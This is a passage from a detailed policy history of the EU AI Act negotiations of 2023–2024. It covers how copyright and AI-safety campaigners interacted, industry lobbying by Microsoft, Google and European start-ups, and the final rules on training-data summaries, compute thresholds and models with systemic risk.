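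One supporter answered the critics with an analogy in which an environmental group wants to stop a coal plant. Local residents also oppose it, but only because it lacks planning permission and would spoil their view. Moving the plant would satisfy the residents but do nothing for the climate. The supporter argued that the group should still back the residents, because delay costs the developer money, new sites are scarce, and some residents may become environmentalists.

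The analogy is persuasive about delay, but it depends on new sites being scarce. An AI company that loses access to one archive may be able to license it, use other text or train in another country. Many rightsholders were hoping for licensing deals, like residents who would drop their objection for a fair price.

### Three ways copyright rules might reduce frontier risk

Copyright rules could reduce the risk from the most capable models by slowing their training, by revealing useful information about them, or by winning political support for other rules. Each of these depends on different assumptions.

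A rule would slow training only if it bound the leading developers, cost them more than they could easily pay, and left them without good substitutes for the works they lost. The largest settlement so far suggests that this is hard to achieve. *Litigation against Generative AI Companies*, by the law firm REVERA, describes how Anthropic agreed to pay authors $1.5 billion, or about $3,000 for each of roughly 500,000 books. The company had to destroy the files it had obtained unlawfully and received no right to use the books in future, but the terms did not cover models already trained on those files. Companies can also soften a lawsuit's effects by settling, which Ellen had overlooked.

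A British judge dismissed most of Getty's case against Stability AI in November 2025. No study seems to have measured whether copyright claims have delayed a frontier model. Licensing costs that smaller rivals could not afford might even strengthen the richest developers, which build most of the models that safety organisations worry about.

Disclosure could help more directly. A column in The Japan Times (2023) argued that secrecy about training data was an obstacle to both fair pay for creators and safe AI. That argument holds only if companies disclose what safety evaluators need. A novelist wants to know whether the data included her novels, while an evaluator might want to know whether it included instructions for making pathogens or questions from the tests used to evaluate the model.

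A full record of training data sources would serve both artists and safety advocates, but the summary in Parliament's draft covered only copyrighted data. It could leave out text written by another AI model, which often has no copyright, and it would not cover a model's safeguards or test results. A confidential record for regulators would probably do more for safety, but it would not help a publisher decide whether to sue.

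Political support is the hardest of these effects to measure. *From Catastrophic to Concrete* (2025), a paper on how to communicate AI risk, argues that warnings of extinction have not produced lasting public pressure, and that everyday harms are a better starting point for regulation. The summary published as CFG's *From catastrophic to concrete* gives some psychological reasons. People avoid thinking about death, underestimate exponential growth and cannot easily connect extinction with their own lives. (CFG, the Centre for Future Generations, is a think tank that co-wrote the paper.)

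This argument applies well to an illustrator who is losing commissions but less well to a publisher negotiating a licence, and the paper concentrates on harms to jobs, relationships and mental health. Greater concern would also have to lead to support for the frontier-risk provisions in particular, and it would have to last after the creators had been paid. Voss's opposition to the high-risk label had already shown that support for creators did not guarantee support for strict risk rules.

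### What followed in Europe

The clearest evidence of contact between the two camps is a "Legal Actions Day" that Ellen helped organise in Brussels in mid-2023. The International Center for Future Generations, apparently an earlier name of CFG, hosted the event. CFG now lists an AI safety fund among its supporters. Ellen had also spoken to leaders of the European Guild for Artificial Intelligence Regulation (EGAIR), which grew out of a campaign that Italian comic artists began in October 2022. In its account of its origins, EGAIR credits the Concept Art Association with helping it find allies and names no safety organisation.

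Ellen's request on Manifund included $40,000 for six months of his own pay, $45,000 to prepare a European copyright case and $48,000 for two lawyers to spend four weeks comparing legal routes. A non-profit concerned with the long-term future would "probably" hire the lawyers if a donor paid. The only offer visible on the page is $500, which Kerry Vaughan made privately to reward Ellen for criticising his own community. Ellen later left the effective altruism movement, according to the forum profile of Remmelt, but still urged readers to fund creators' lawsuits in *What are ways to prevent development of dangerous AI?*

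There is no public record that safety donors paid for a European copyright case. CEPIC, an association of picture agencies, lists several suits, including one by Danish media companies against OpenAI and one by two Italian film and television companies against Perplexity, an AI search firm. In both, the rightsholders sued in their own names. Lovelace reported in *Authors' coalition scorns EU rules that tore up AI protections* that a representative of European authors still expected litigation to "burn millions of Euros" in 2026. Private support remains possible, because Ellen withheld some details to keep companies from preparing a defence.

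Safety organisations have paid creative people to spread the organisations' message. ControlAI, a British non-profit, sponsors online video makers, and The Philadelphia Inquirer (2026) reported that one paid collaboration reached 1.6 million views. The selected awards in the Future of Life Institute's *2025 Grants* include money for the production company HITRECORD to make content about AI risks and for a fellowship that helps people start careers in European AI policy, but none for a rightsholder group.

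The closest the two groups came to a formal alliance was in the United States. *The Pro-Human AI Declaration* (2026) calls for a ban on developing superintelligence until there is broad scientific consensus that it is safe. The Future of Life Institute lists SAG-AFTRA, the American performers' union, among its supporters. But the declaration's main text does not mention copyright, so the technology institute of the AFL-CIO, the American trade union federation, had to ask for copyright protection in a separate statement.

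## The trilogues, June to December 2023

Spain held the Council presidency in the second half of 2023 and negotiated on behalf of the member states. The Council of the European Union's *Proposal for a Regulation of the European Parliament and of the Council* (2023), a note dated 24 November from Spain to the member states' ambassadors, gives the dates of the political meetings. At the first, on 14 June, the negotiators mostly stated their priorities. In July they dealt with support for innovation, and in early October with the list of high-risk uses. On 24 October they agreed on how to classify AI systems as high-risk, but they only explored the options for foundation models. They then had six weeks until the fifth meeting, on 6 December, where they also had to settle eleven other topics, including face recognition by the police and an exception for national security.

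### What the companies asked for

Google and Microsoft sent position papers to the member states during the talks. The Swedish government released some of this material to Corporate Europe Observatory, which published it.

Microsoft's *EU Artificial Intelligence Act* (2023), dated 11 September, is the clearest evidence that industry opposed both sets of duties together. It proposes a single list of changes to Article 28b, Parliament's article on foundation models. The changes would delete the references to "independent experts", whom Parliament wanted to involve in assessing risks and testing models, and the requirement to publish a summary of copyrighted training data.

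Microsoft had already promised outside auditors access to its new and highly capable models, but it thought requiring this for every foundation model was disproportionate. It argued that there were too few qualified auditors and that the draft did not explain who counted as independent. The second complaint was fair, and the Mozilla Foundation, which wanted to keep the independent experts, also warned that without criteria for independence their involvement could become a "performative check-box exercise".

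On copyright, Microsoft argued that the EU had created the text-and-data-mining exception with machine learning in mind, and that having to publish a burdensome summary would discourage companies from relying on it. It said a developer should only have to show that it had a process for respecting opt-outs. Under that rule, a newspaper would have had to trust that the process worked. Microsoft was willing to describe its data sources in documentation for companies building on its models, so at least part of its objection was to publishing the information rather than compiling it.

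Another of its edits would have replaced "reasonably foreseeable" risks with "identified" ones. The text would then not have covered the risk of a model helping somebody write malware if its developer had never checked for it.

Google called copyright disclosure "unnecessary and difficult to implement", and Meta said the Act was "not the right place to regulate copyright", according to Corporate Europe Observatory. Meta also sent governments a 134-page table formatted like the negotiators' working document, with its preferred wording in the fourth column, where the negotiators would have written the agreed text.

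The same companies were more accommodating about opt-outs. According to Wolters Kluwer's *Generative AI and copyright*, OpenAI, Microsoft and Google accepted in submissions to the US Copyright Office that autumn that developers should respect opt-outs, at least voluntarily. But each company offered its own tool, so publishers would have had to opt out separately with every developer and still could not have checked whether they had complied.

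The US government supported the companies on outside checks. In August it sent European policymakers suggested edits, including one saying that the experts "need only be 'sufficiently' independent, not necessarily fully independent". Corporate Europe Observatory, which cites Politico for this, mentions no American request about copyright.

### The meeting counts

Corporate Europe Observatory also counted lobby meetings on AI. Members of Parliament reported 277 between January and 12 October 2023. Two-thirds of these (185) were with companies or trade associations, up from 56% in 2019–2022, and about a tenth were with civil society. Commissioners and their senior staff held 97 meetings, of which 84 were with industry (ten of them with Google), twelve with civil society and one with academics.

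For the parliamentary figures, the group used members' own reports of their meetings, collected by Parltrack, a website that tracks Parliament's work. It counted a meeting as being about AI if the title or a related field mentioned AI in any language. It sorted the lobbyists into categories using public information. The method is reasonable, but it misses unreported meetings and any whose description did not mention AI. It also has no separate category for rightsholders. A publishers' association would presumably count as a trade association, so some of the "industry" meetings may have been with people who wanted stricter rules.

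The counts are also a poor guide to the trilogues. Of the 277 parliamentary meetings, 225 took place before Parliament's vote in June. Neither count includes meetings with national governments, which did the most to change the talks in November.

The group describes its work as exposing and challenging corporate influence on the EU. It ended its report on the AI Act by comparing technology companies to the tobacco industry, which it noted had been kept away from lawmakers. This standpoint is a reason for caution about the group's conclusion that lobbying "largely succeeded" in preventing strong rules, which it reached before the talks had ended. The standpoint does not make the group's numbers wrong, and anybody can read the papers it published.

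### A stricter tier for the most capable models

In October the negotiators considered treating the largest models differently. Developers of all foundation models would have some basic duties. Developers of "very capable" models, with abilities that "may not yet be fully understood", would also need a strategy for reducing risks and regular checks by independent auditors. The Future Society estimated that about ten companies would fall into this tier, including Google, Microsoft, OpenAI, Meta and Amazon. A separate category would cover general-purpose systems used "at scale".

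Parliament gave up its plan to impose the same rules on every foundation model, as the law firm Taylor Wessing (2023) pointed out.

On 13 October, four days before the press reported the tiers, Microsoft sent governments an updated paper asking that the Act cover only the most capable models. Corporate Europe Observatory saw this as proof of inside knowledge. Microsoft probably did know of the plans, but it did not need a highly placed source. According to a Council presidency note of 17 October, Spain had consulted all the national delegations on its plans between 4 and 12 October, so dozens of officials could have passed them on.

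Negotiators also had to decide how to identify a very capable model. One option was to measure the computing used to train it in floating-point operations, which are basic arithmetic calculations. Google's *Considerations regarding a tiered approach for foundation models and general purpose AI* (2023) argued against this measure because two developers can use the same amount of computing while only one tests its model carefully. It added that better algorithms produce the same performance with less computing, and that a small model can learn from the outputs of a large one. Google proposed judging models by their performance instead, and compared this to crash-testing a car rather than inspecting how the factory built it.

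These were sound technical points. But Google also acknowledged that nobody had established the necessary tests, wanted voluntary codes to define them, and opposed compulsory testing by outsiders before and after release. Developers would have helped write the tests and then run them themselves. The amount of computing used to train a model is a cruder measure, but a developer knows it before release and has less room to argue about it.

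By early November the presidency had drafted rules requiring developers of the most powerful models to register them in an EU database, assess systemic risks (roughly, risks to society as a whole) and undergo audits. Akin Gump's *Further Progress on Clarifying Obligations on AI Foundation Models* (2023) adds that the Commission alone would enforce some of the duties and could demand access to a model. The Council wanted the Commission to set the criteria for this top tier within 18 months, while Parliament wanted them written into the law.

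Parliament had asked for a summary of copyrighted training data. The presidency's draft went further, requiring a summary of all "content used to train the model" and information on the developer's copyright policy. Developers of generative models would also have to demonstrate that they complied with EU copyright law, including the opt-out.

### The paper from France, Germany and Italy

On 9 November, at a Council working group meeting, several governments led by France, Germany and Italy turned against any binding rules for foundation models. Parliament's representatives reportedly left two hours early because there was nothing more to discuss. Later that month, Reuters' *Germany, France and Italy reach agreement on future AI regulation* (2023) reported on a joint paper by the three countries.

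France, Germany and Italy's *An innovation-friendly approach based on European values for the AI Act* (2023) proposed "mandatory self-regulation through codes of conduct" and rejected the two tiers. The only compulsory element was a model card, a document describing what a model can do and where it fails. The card might include the number of parameters (the adjustable values inside a model), the intended use, and the results of bias studies and red-teaming, in which testers try to make a model misbehave. A governance body could check the cards. There would be no penalties at first, but if developers repeatedly broke the transparency rules and failed to correct this, the EU could create them after an observation period and an impact assessment.

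The three governments did not mention copyright or include training data in their examples of what a card should contain. Their plan would therefore have removed the training-data summary along with the risk duties. Wolters Kluwer's article warned at the time that, although the argument was mainly about innovation and safety, the copyright duties were in the same set of rules and would be removed with them.

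Two start-ups strongly influenced this change of position. Mistral, launched in May 2023, raised €105 million within four weeks and had about 18 employees. Its co-founding adviser, the former French digital minister Cédric O, wrote that the Act's rules for foundation models would in effect prohibit European language models. That summer, 150 European companies signed an open letter against Parliament's text that he had helped start. The other start-up, Aleph Alpha, had just secured about $500 million in funding. Both companies argued that heavy regulation would leave them further behind their American and Chinese competitors.

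*Big Tech lobbying is derailing the AI Act*, an article by the Corporate Europe Observatory campaigner Vranken, credits O with "a key role" in changing the French government's position. Taylor Wessing, a law firm that was not campaigning on the issue, also wrote that the governments acted under pressure from national AI companies. Neither source quotes an internal ministry document. They also don't name an Italian model maker, so Italy's support needs another explanation. In October, officials from all three countries had met industry representatives to discuss cooperation on AI, and the German economy minister, Robert Habeck, called for "innovation-friendly regulation". The governments may already have been receptive to the companies' arguments.

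### The developers' case

The argument about cost was strongest against Parliament's June text, which gave every foundation model the same risk duties. Testing and paperwork cost a company of 18 people proportionally far more than they cost Google. Trade associations from across Europe made a broader version of this argument in DIGITALEUROPE's *Let's give AI in Europe a fighting chance* (2023), citing Commission data showing that a firm with 50 employees could pay well over €300,000 to put a single AI product on the market under the Act. That figure was for products, so it is little help in estimating the cost of testing a large model.

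A tier for the largest models would have spared most small developers the stricter duties. Mistral and Aleph Alpha could answer that they intended to catch up with the largest developers, and that the duties would begin to apply to them just as they succeeded.

*Open letter AI Act and signatories*, a published copy of the companies' letter, calls for Europe to be part of the "technological avant-garde". As evidence on competitiveness, the associations cited figures that only 8% of European companies used AI and that barely 3% of the world's AI "unicorns", private start-ups worth over a billion dollars, came from the EU. These figures establish that Europe was behind, but it was behind before the Act existed, so they cannot show how much difference the new rules would make.

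The developers' third argument was that the law should regulate uses of AI rather than the technology itself. CCIA Europe, which represents large technology companies, and 14 other associations wanted rules only for high-risk applications. Germany's digital minister, Volker Wissing, agreed and told Reuters that this was necessary to "play in the top AI league worldwide", The Decoder reported.

This approach would have kept the Act consistent with its original design, but the article *A law for foundation models* repeated the objection that such models have no intended purpose to regulate. Google's own paper partly supports this objection. Arguing against counting users, Google wrote that risk comes from the "presence of harmful capabilities" in a model. If so, the developer is the first who can look for them.

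Industry opponents of the copyright duties argued in part that existing law was enough. The technology-industry blog Project DISCO argued that publishers were already blocking crawlers to negotiate payment, and that some had signed deals. The German digital association Bitkom (2023) wanted no copyright provisions in the Act.

On 27 November six associations, including CCIA and DOT Europe, objected to both the risk duties and the copyright duties in one letter. They opposed classifying models as "highly capable" by measures not clearly linked to risk. They also called the copyright duties "out of place" in a law about health, safety and fundamental rights, and noted that nobody had carried out an impact assessment of them. The risk duties had no impact assessment either, since the Commission's 2021 proposal had contained neither set of duties.

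### What the other groups tried to save

Organisations of writers, performers, composers and other creative workers wanted to keep disclosure requirements. Their joint statement, *For an innovation and creator friendly AI Act*, published by CIAM, an international council of music creators, asked for the highest level of transparency about training data and for visible or audible labels on AI content. The organisations said they were "deeply alarmed" by attempts to replace real obligations with self-regulation. They warned of misinformation but did not ask for models to be tested for dangerous capabilities.

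They also asked that the Act not explicitly mention the opt-out in Article 4 of the Copyright Directive, which in their view had yet to prove its legitimacy. According to Wolters Kluwer's article, a reference to Article 4 would strengthen creators' position considerably. Both views make sense, because the reference would oblige developers to respect opt-outs but would also support the idea that they may use everything else without asking.

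Safety organisations wanted to keep outside testing and were willing to have it cover fewer models. *RCG Position Paper* (Bas, 2023), written for Riesgos Catastróficos Globales, a group concerned with global catastrophic risks, proposed a category of "frontier models". The category would start at 10²⁴ floating-point operations, a level only seven existing models exceeded. Independent evaluators would check whether a model could deceive people or copy itself without human help, and the results would help decide whether the developer could release it. Developers would also have to monitor use and prepare for incidents.

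Bas argued that limiting the rules to a handful of companies "could justify even more stringent obligations". He acknowledged several of the weaknesses of computing thresholds that Google had listed, and wanted regulators to combine the thresholds with other measures. He made no demand about copyright.

Digital-rights groups fought to keep duties on original developers. In a letter to Parliament's negotiators, the Mozilla Foundation repeated the main demands of the experts' April brief, including a broad definition of which AI the rules would cover. Its position was nearly the opposite of Bas's plan, although Mozilla and Bas both wanted independent experts. Mozilla's published points do not mention copyright.

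AlgorithmWatch's *Expert Policy Proposal* originally included a recommendation on copyright law. On 15 September the organisation deleted it, updated the list of authors and asked readers to use only the new version. It gave no reason in its correction notice. The contributors may have disagreed over the recommendation, which would fit the long-standing divisions over copyright among people who otherwise agreed about AI.

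The open-culture groups still wanted disclosure without stricter copyright. Creative Commons' *CC and Communia Statement on Transparency in the EU AI Act* (2023), published the day before the October trilogue, supported openness about all training data, not only the copyrighted part. The groups also asked for lighter duties for small and open-source developers, but did not ask for model testing.

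None of the main statements of that autumn appears to be a joint letter from rightsholder and safety organisations. The creators described themselves as representing creative workers, Bas wrote for one organisation, and Mozilla sent its own letter. The complete list of signatories is not available for every statement, and there may have been a less prominent joint letter or private contact between the groups. Still, the known texts fit separate campaigns much better than joint action, because the groups asked for different things and did not adopt each other's demands. Their opponents did address copyright and safety together, in the letter of 27 November.

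### The December compromise

On 19 November the Commission offered a text that borrowed from both sides. It kept a stricter tier, replaced the term "foundation model" with "general-purpose AI model", and added model cards and codes of practice. Technology's Legal Edge's *EU AI Act update latest developments and potential roadblocks ahead* (2023) traces both additions to the three governments' paper. Taylor Wessing noted that the text did not mention penalties.

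Parliament accepted a code of conduct but also wanted binding duties. For models with systemic risk, it insisted on rules for cybersecurity, evaluation and testing. A technical meeting on 27 November ended without progress, and the presidency said it would not go beyond codes of conduct, according to Agence Europe's *AI Act, European co-legislators still looking for solutions to break deadlock*. The same day, Amnesty International urged France, Germany and Italy to stop delaying the law.

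The next day's presidency proposal from the Council of the European Union went further than that. Spain assured the other governments that it contained "only very limited obligations", but these were legal duties, and codes of practice were one way to comply with them. Every provider of a general-purpose model would have to:

- evaluate the model using standard methods;
- keep technical documentation and inform companies building on the model;
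- adopt a policy for respecting copyright and opt-outs;
- publish a summary of the training content, using an official template;
- make AI-generated output detectable.

Providers of models with systemic risk would also have to assess and reduce those risks, report serious incidents and protect the model against cyberattacks. A model would enter this tier if its training used more than 10²⁶ floating-point operations, or if it had at least 10,000 registered business users in the EU. The Commission could add other models. The computing threshold was a hundred times higher than the one Bas had suggested. Only seven models exceeded his threshold, so the higher one might not have covered any model then available.

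At the ambassadors' meeting on 1 December, France still preferred self-regulation, while other countries were more flexible, according to Table.Media's *AI Act dispute over foundation models and GPAI before the trilogue*. The ambassadors nevertheless approved a revised mandate that day, Agence Europe's *Member States approve Presidency of EU Council's revised negotiating mandate* reported.

The final trilogue began on 6 December, and the negotiators soon reached a provisional agreement on general-purpose AI models. Open Future's *Final compromise language on GPAI systems and open source emerges* (2023) summarises it from a document that Euractiv had seen. The computing threshold fell to 10²⁵. A model no longer entered the upper tier automatically because of its number of business users. Instead, that number became one of the criteria that the AI Office, a new body within the Commission, could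 use to add models to the tier.

The agreement also exempted open-source models, which anybody can download and modify, from most of the rules. Their providers would still need a copyright policy and a training-data summary, and the risk duties would still apply to any model with systemic risk. Negotiators reached a political deal on the whole Act on 8 December.

| | Parliament, June | Presidency proposal, 28 November | Compromise, early December |
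|---|---|---|---|
| Models with risk-reduction duties | All foundation models | Above 10²⁶ operations, or 10,000 business users, or added by decision | Above 10²⁵ operations, or added by decision |
| Models needing a training-data summary | Generative models | All general-purpose models | All general-purpose models |
| What the summary covers | Copyrighted data | All training content | Training data, subject to trade secrets |
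| Copyright policy | Not required | Required | Required |

### Did copyright gain at the expense of safety?

Over six months, the negotiators narrowed the duty to reduce risks from all foundation models to a few of the largest, and extended the copyright duties from generative models to all general-purpose ones. A reader who compared only the first and last texts might conclude that the negotiators had given up safety rules to save copyright rules.

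The order of events makes this unlikely. Parliament accepted the tiers in October, before the three governments rejected binding rules and put the copyright duties in danger. At least one safety organisation was asking for such a tier that same month, because it expected stricter duties in return for narrower coverage. A threshold based on computing also suits safety rules far better than copyright rules. A small image generator can copy an illustrator's work as easily as a large one, whereas the dangers that worried Bas came mainly from the most capable models.

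The copyright duties were also politically easier to keep. They relied on a directive that the member states had already adopted. In November DIGITALEUROPE and its partners supported limiting the rules for foundation models to "transparency standards". They opposed copyright disclosure and did not mean to include it, but negotiators looking for common ground could treat the summary as a form of transparency. Creators and open-culture groups disagreed about the opt-out, but both wanted some kind of disclosure.

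The presidency's papers also give some direct evidence. Spain was willing to put an exchange in writing, as in its note of 24 November, where it offered to restore the Commission's control over emergency exemptions from safety checks in exchange for dropping Parliament's demand that a judge approve them. Its proposal on general-purpose models contains no such exchange between copyright and risk. Spain asked governments to accept both sets of duties as one package. Negotiators may have made an unwritten bargain in the final meeting, but between 28 November and the compromise, the computing threshold became ten times stricter and the copyright duties stayed in place. Both camps got more than the three governments had wanted.

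Rightsholders did not get everything they wanted. The summary now covered more material, but developers could invoke trade secrets. The presidency's proposal also included the reference to Article 4 that the creators had asked lawmakers to leave out.

The more serious loss for safety organisations was outside checking of models. The October plan had included independent auditors for the most capable models, and Parliament's text had referred to independent experts. Neither appears among the developers' duties in the presidency's proposal of 28 November. Microsoft had asked in September for the reference to experts to be removed, and in August the US government had wanted to relax the requirement that they be independent. No rightsholder group is known to have asked for either change.

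## The last French objections and the text that became law

The December deal still needed the member states' approval. Before Christmas, three of the largest, France, Germany and Italy, declined to endorse it at a meeting of deputy ambassadors because they had not seen the final text, according to Bird & Bird's *Technical efforts underway to push AI Act across the finish line*. Their complaint was fair, since the negotiators had agreed on the main points but officials were still working on the recitals.

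Belgium took over the Council presidency in January and presented the complete text on the 24th, nine days before the ambassadors' vote. Bertuzzi (2024), who covered the talks for Euractiv, wrote that the Belgians gave governments a "take-it-or-leave-it" choice. They resisted major changes that might have lost them Parliament's support, and kept to a tight timetable partly to limit last-minute lobbying.

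Four member states can block a law in the Council if they represent more than 35% of the EU's population. France, Germany and Italy had almost half the population, so they needed only one more government. European Digital Rights (EDRi) reported in *Council to vote on EU AI Act* (2024) that France and Germany had tried to build a blocking minority. Some countries also discussed reopening the trilogue, according to Genna's *The regulation of foundation models in the EU AI Act* (2024).

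### France's case against a public summary

Open Future's *Compromise text approved by the Member States* (2024) noted two remaining French objections to the rules on general-purpose models. France considered the duty to disclose training data too broad and the computing threshold for models with systemic risk too low. A higher threshold would have exempted more models from the systemic-risk provisions.

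France argued that a public summary of training data would expose trade secrets. Le Monde quoted a government source worried about developers' "recettes de fabrication", or manufacturing recipes. According to Communia's account of the newspaper's report, France wanted a third party to collect rightsholders' requests and pass them to the companies, instead of a public summary. Mangin, in *EU Member States voice their concerns and questions before voting*, mentioned the related idea that companies might pay the cultural sector for data without making this entirely public.

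The concern had some basis, because developers spend a lot of money finding and filtering data, and a rival that knew their sources could save some of that effort. Rightsholders could also use a summary to identify whom to sue, which gave companies another reason to dislike it.

Communia replied three days before the vote. It argued that the text already protected trade secrets, because a recital asked for a summary "comprehensive in its scope instead of technically detailed". A developer could list its main datasets and describe its other sources in a few paragraphs. Communia compared this to the ingredient list on a Coca-Cola bottle, which does not reveal the recipe. It also thought the third party would be unworkable, because everyone who publishes online is a rightsholder. It objected that rightsholders would use the answers mainly as leverage in negotiations, while researchers and the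 public would learn nothing.

Communia was right about the public, but its argument against a third party is less conclusive. An intermediary with access to the full data could have told a novelist whether it included her book, which she often could not learn from a list of datasets. However, the reports of the French plan describe somebody who forwards requests and do not mention access to the data.

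The French government was divided. Bertuzzi reported that the economy ministry was critical of the deal, while the culture ministry wanted to protect rightsholders and the interior ministry was satisfied with the exceptions for law enforcement. The French trade publication Electron Libre, however, accused Rima Abdul-Malak of evading the subject of disclosure in her last speech as culture minister, which she gave to an audience of authors.

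### The campaigns for a yes vote

On 26 January the Authors' Rights Initiative, the coalition of creative guilds, sent an open letter to Chancellor Olaf Scholz and four members of his government. This time collecting societies and associations from the press, publishing, film and music industries supported it. The coalition asked Germany to approve the draft "without further restrictions to the detriment of artists". It said the text gave creators "the absolute minimum level of protection" and did not overregulate technology companies.

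On 1 February, the day before the vote, a coalition of more than 200 organisations appealed to all member states. IFPI's *EU AI Act Joint statement from European creators and rightsholders* (2024) called the duties on general-purpose models "light-touch" and "a minimum basis" for making sure developers asked permission.

Neither text discusses dangerous capabilities, though the German letter complains in passing that technology companies escape responsibility for "the risks for society". In 2023 the guilds had needed an argument about risk to get copyright into a safety clause, but by 2024 copyright had its own clauses.

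Other groups made separate appeals in the same week. The Future Society's *TFS supports the approval of the EU AI Act* (2024) praised the testing and cybersecurity duties for models with systemic risk and the public summaries of training data. It warned that a new law would take at least two more years. The Ada Lovelace Institute (2024), a British research organisation, said that delay until 2025 or later would put the EU "back to square one". EDRi disliked much of the Act, especially its exceptions for the police, but feared that a more right-wing Parliament after the June elections might split off the disputed parts, including general-purpose AI, and weaken or drop them.

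At least one safety organisation defended a provision that rightsholders wanted when it praised training-data summaries. It did so in its own statement, so the week's appeals look separate rather than coordinated.

### France gives way

Germany changed its position first. On 30 January its digital minister, Wissing, announced that the country would support the Act, after his party, the liberal FDP, dropped its objections. According to Bertuzzi, Wissing's coalition partners had left him isolated. Italy had no leading AI start-up to defend and did not want a quarrel while it chaired the G7. France could no longer hope to block the law and accepted it "with strict conditions". On 2 February all 27 ambassadors voted in favour.

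Agence Europe's *AI Act, Member States give green light to political agreement* reported that France had obtained regular updates of the threshold for systemic risk and a mention of business secrecy in a recital. "We have been heard", the French economy ministry said.

These were modest gains. The threshold stayed at 10²⁵ floating-point operations, and the Commission can raise or lower it. Philipp Hacker, a German law professor, had already asked for it to be lowered to 10²⁴ in *Statement on the AI Act Trilogue Results* (2023).

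The changes to the recital on the summary helped both sides. The December wording, quoted in Keller's *A first look at the copyright relevant parts in the final AI Act compromise*, required the summary to be "comprehensive in its scope". The final Recital 107 requires it to be only "generally comprehensive" and to take account of trade secrets, but adds that it should help copyright holders and others with legitimate interests enforce their rights. The negotiators had already accepted in December that trade secrets would limit disclosure, so it is hard to tell how much France added. ANSA's *EU countries reach agreement on AI* (2024) described the French doubts as "postponed" to the implementation of the law.

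### Whether the copyright campaign protected the risk rules

The ambassadors voted on the Act as a whole, so any government that supported it for the sake of authors and publishers also voted for the frontier-risk provisions. A failed vote could have ended both those provisions and the copyright ones. The rightsholders' campaign therefore helped the safety organisations, whatever its purpose.

It is uncertain whether the campaign changed any votes. Wissing gave way four days after the date on the German letter, but Bertuzzi credits Wissing's coalition partners and does not mention the letter. The Europe-wide appeal came after Germany had already switched. The best evidence of influence is that the French culture ministry opposed the economy ministry. However, the interior ministry also disagreed with the economy ministry, and France held out until it had lost its main ally.

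The copyright provisions also made the vote harder to win, because the summary was one of France's two remaining objections. The rightsholders defended the deal mainly for its copyright duties, and nothing in their letters suggests that they would have objected if Belgium had offered France a higher threshold and left the summary alone. The Belgian presidency probably did more than the rightsholders to protect the frontier-risk provisions, because it refused to let governments reopen parts of the deal.

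### What every provider must do

Parliament approved the Act on 13 March 2024, and it entered into force on 1 August, as Smuha, in *Introductory Note to Regulation 2024/1689*, records. The duties on general-purpose models began to apply a year later. Article 53(1), which the European Commission's *Article 53* page reproduces, requires providers to:

- (a) keep technical documentation on the model, including its training, testing and evaluation results, and give it to the AI Office or national authorities on request;
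- (b) give companies that build on the model enough information to understand its abilities and limits and to meet their own legal duties;
- (c) have a policy for complying with EU copyright law, and in particular for identifying and respecting opt-outs;
- (d) publish a "sufficiently detailed summary" of the training content, using a template from the AI Office.

Keller considered point (c) more important than it looked. Companies already had to obey copyright law, but the clause refers directly to opt-outs under Article 4 of the Copyright Directive. In Keller's view, this reference should settle whether the text-and-data-mining exception covers AI training, which is why creators had asked lawmakers to leave it out. The reference is strong evidence that the legislators of 2024 believed the exception applied, but the AI Act did not amend the directive, and the Court of Justice has the final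 authority to interpret it.

Three recitals explain how far the copyright duties go. Recital 107 keeps the examples Communia had cited: a list of the main datasets and a prose account of the other sources. Creative Commons' *On Openness & Copyright, EU AI Act Final Version* welcomed this approach, which the group had suggested in response to Parliament's draft.

Recital 106 extends the policy in point (c) to training done abroad. Suppose a company copies a French newspaper's articles in a country where this is legal without permission, trains a model there and sells it in Europe. The copying may not break European copyright law, because copyright generally applies country by country. According to the recital, the company should still have a policy that meets European standards, so that nobody gains an advantage in the EU market by training under weaker rules.

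The legal basis for extending the rules to training abroad is weak. *All AIs on the EU* (2025) points out that Article 53 does not mention such training and that recitals do not have the same legal force as articles. Keller thought the extension was necessary but was unsure it was legally feasible. Creative Commons feared that the most restrictive country's rules would become a global standard. *Copyright, the AI Act and Extraterritoriality* (Quintais, 2025) examines whether the Act improperly reaches beyond Europe's borders.

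The third recital, the European Commission's *Recital 108*, limits enforcement. Under it, the AI Office should monitor whether a company has a policy and has published a summary, but without a "work-by-work assessment" of the training data. The French newspaper cannot ask the AI Office to check whether a developer used its articles. It can read the summary and, if it suspects an infringement, sue under ordinary copyright law.

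### The open-source exemption

Article 53(2) kept the open-source exemption from the December compromise. The exemption covers points (a) and (b) but not the copyright policy or the summary. A model qualifies only if its licence lets people use, change and share it. The provider must also publish the model's parameters, including the weights (the numbers the model learned in training), and information on its architecture and use.

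The split makes sense because somebody who downloads the weights can study how the model behaves, but usually cannot tell which books or articles it was trained on. For an exempt model, the public summary may be the only account of the training data that the Act requires. Genna pointed out that if a loose community of volunteers built the model, it is unclear who has to write the summary.

The exemption does not apply to open-source models with systemic risk. Hacker thought it was still too generous. He argued that anyone who has downloaded a model can easily remove its safety measures, and he would have banned the open release even of models trained with 10²³ operations, a hundredth of the systemic-risk threshold. Creative Commons welcomed the "breathing room" for open-source developers. The exemption thus divided supporters of training-data disclosure, some of whom valued openness for its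 own sake while others feared that released weights would be misused.

### Models with systemic risk

Under Article 51, a model belongs in the upper tier if it has "high impact capabilities", meaning that it matches or exceeds the most advanced models. Genna called the definition tautological. In practice the main test is whether the model's training used more than 10²⁵ floating-point operations, in which case the article presumes that it has such capabilities. The European Commission can also add a model below the threshold if its abilities or impact are equivalent.

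A provider must notify the Commission within two weeks of reaching the threshold, or of learning that it will. According to JD Supra's *EU Unanimously Approves Comprehensive Artificial Intelligence Act*, the provider can still argue that its model poses no systemic risk.

Article 55 adds four duties for these models. The provider must evaluate the model with state-of-the-art methods, including adversarial testing (red-teaming), and must assess and reduce systemic risks. It must report serious incidents to the AI Office and protect the model and the hardware that runs it from attack. artificialintelligenceact.eu's *Article 55* also defines systemic risk, which covers serious effects on health, safety, public security, fundamental rights or society as a whole. Recital 110 mentions more specific risks, including biological weapons, cyberattacks and models that copy themselves, which in 2023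 Bas had wanted evaluators to test for.

Hacker estimated in December 2023 that only GPT-4, possibly Google's Gemini and perhaps one or two other models exceeded the threshold. He wanted the rules to cover GPT-3.5 and its rivals as well, and cited an estimate by The Future Society that compliance would cost about 1% of what such models cost to develop. The Future Society was campaigning for the rules, so readers should treat its figure with some caution, but even several times that amount would not have stopped a well-funded company.

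### Two models compared

A common rule of thumb for estimating how much computing a training run needs is:

operations ≈ 6 × parameters × training tokens

For each token of text, the computer performs about two operations per parameter to run the model, and about four more to work out how to adjust the parameters.

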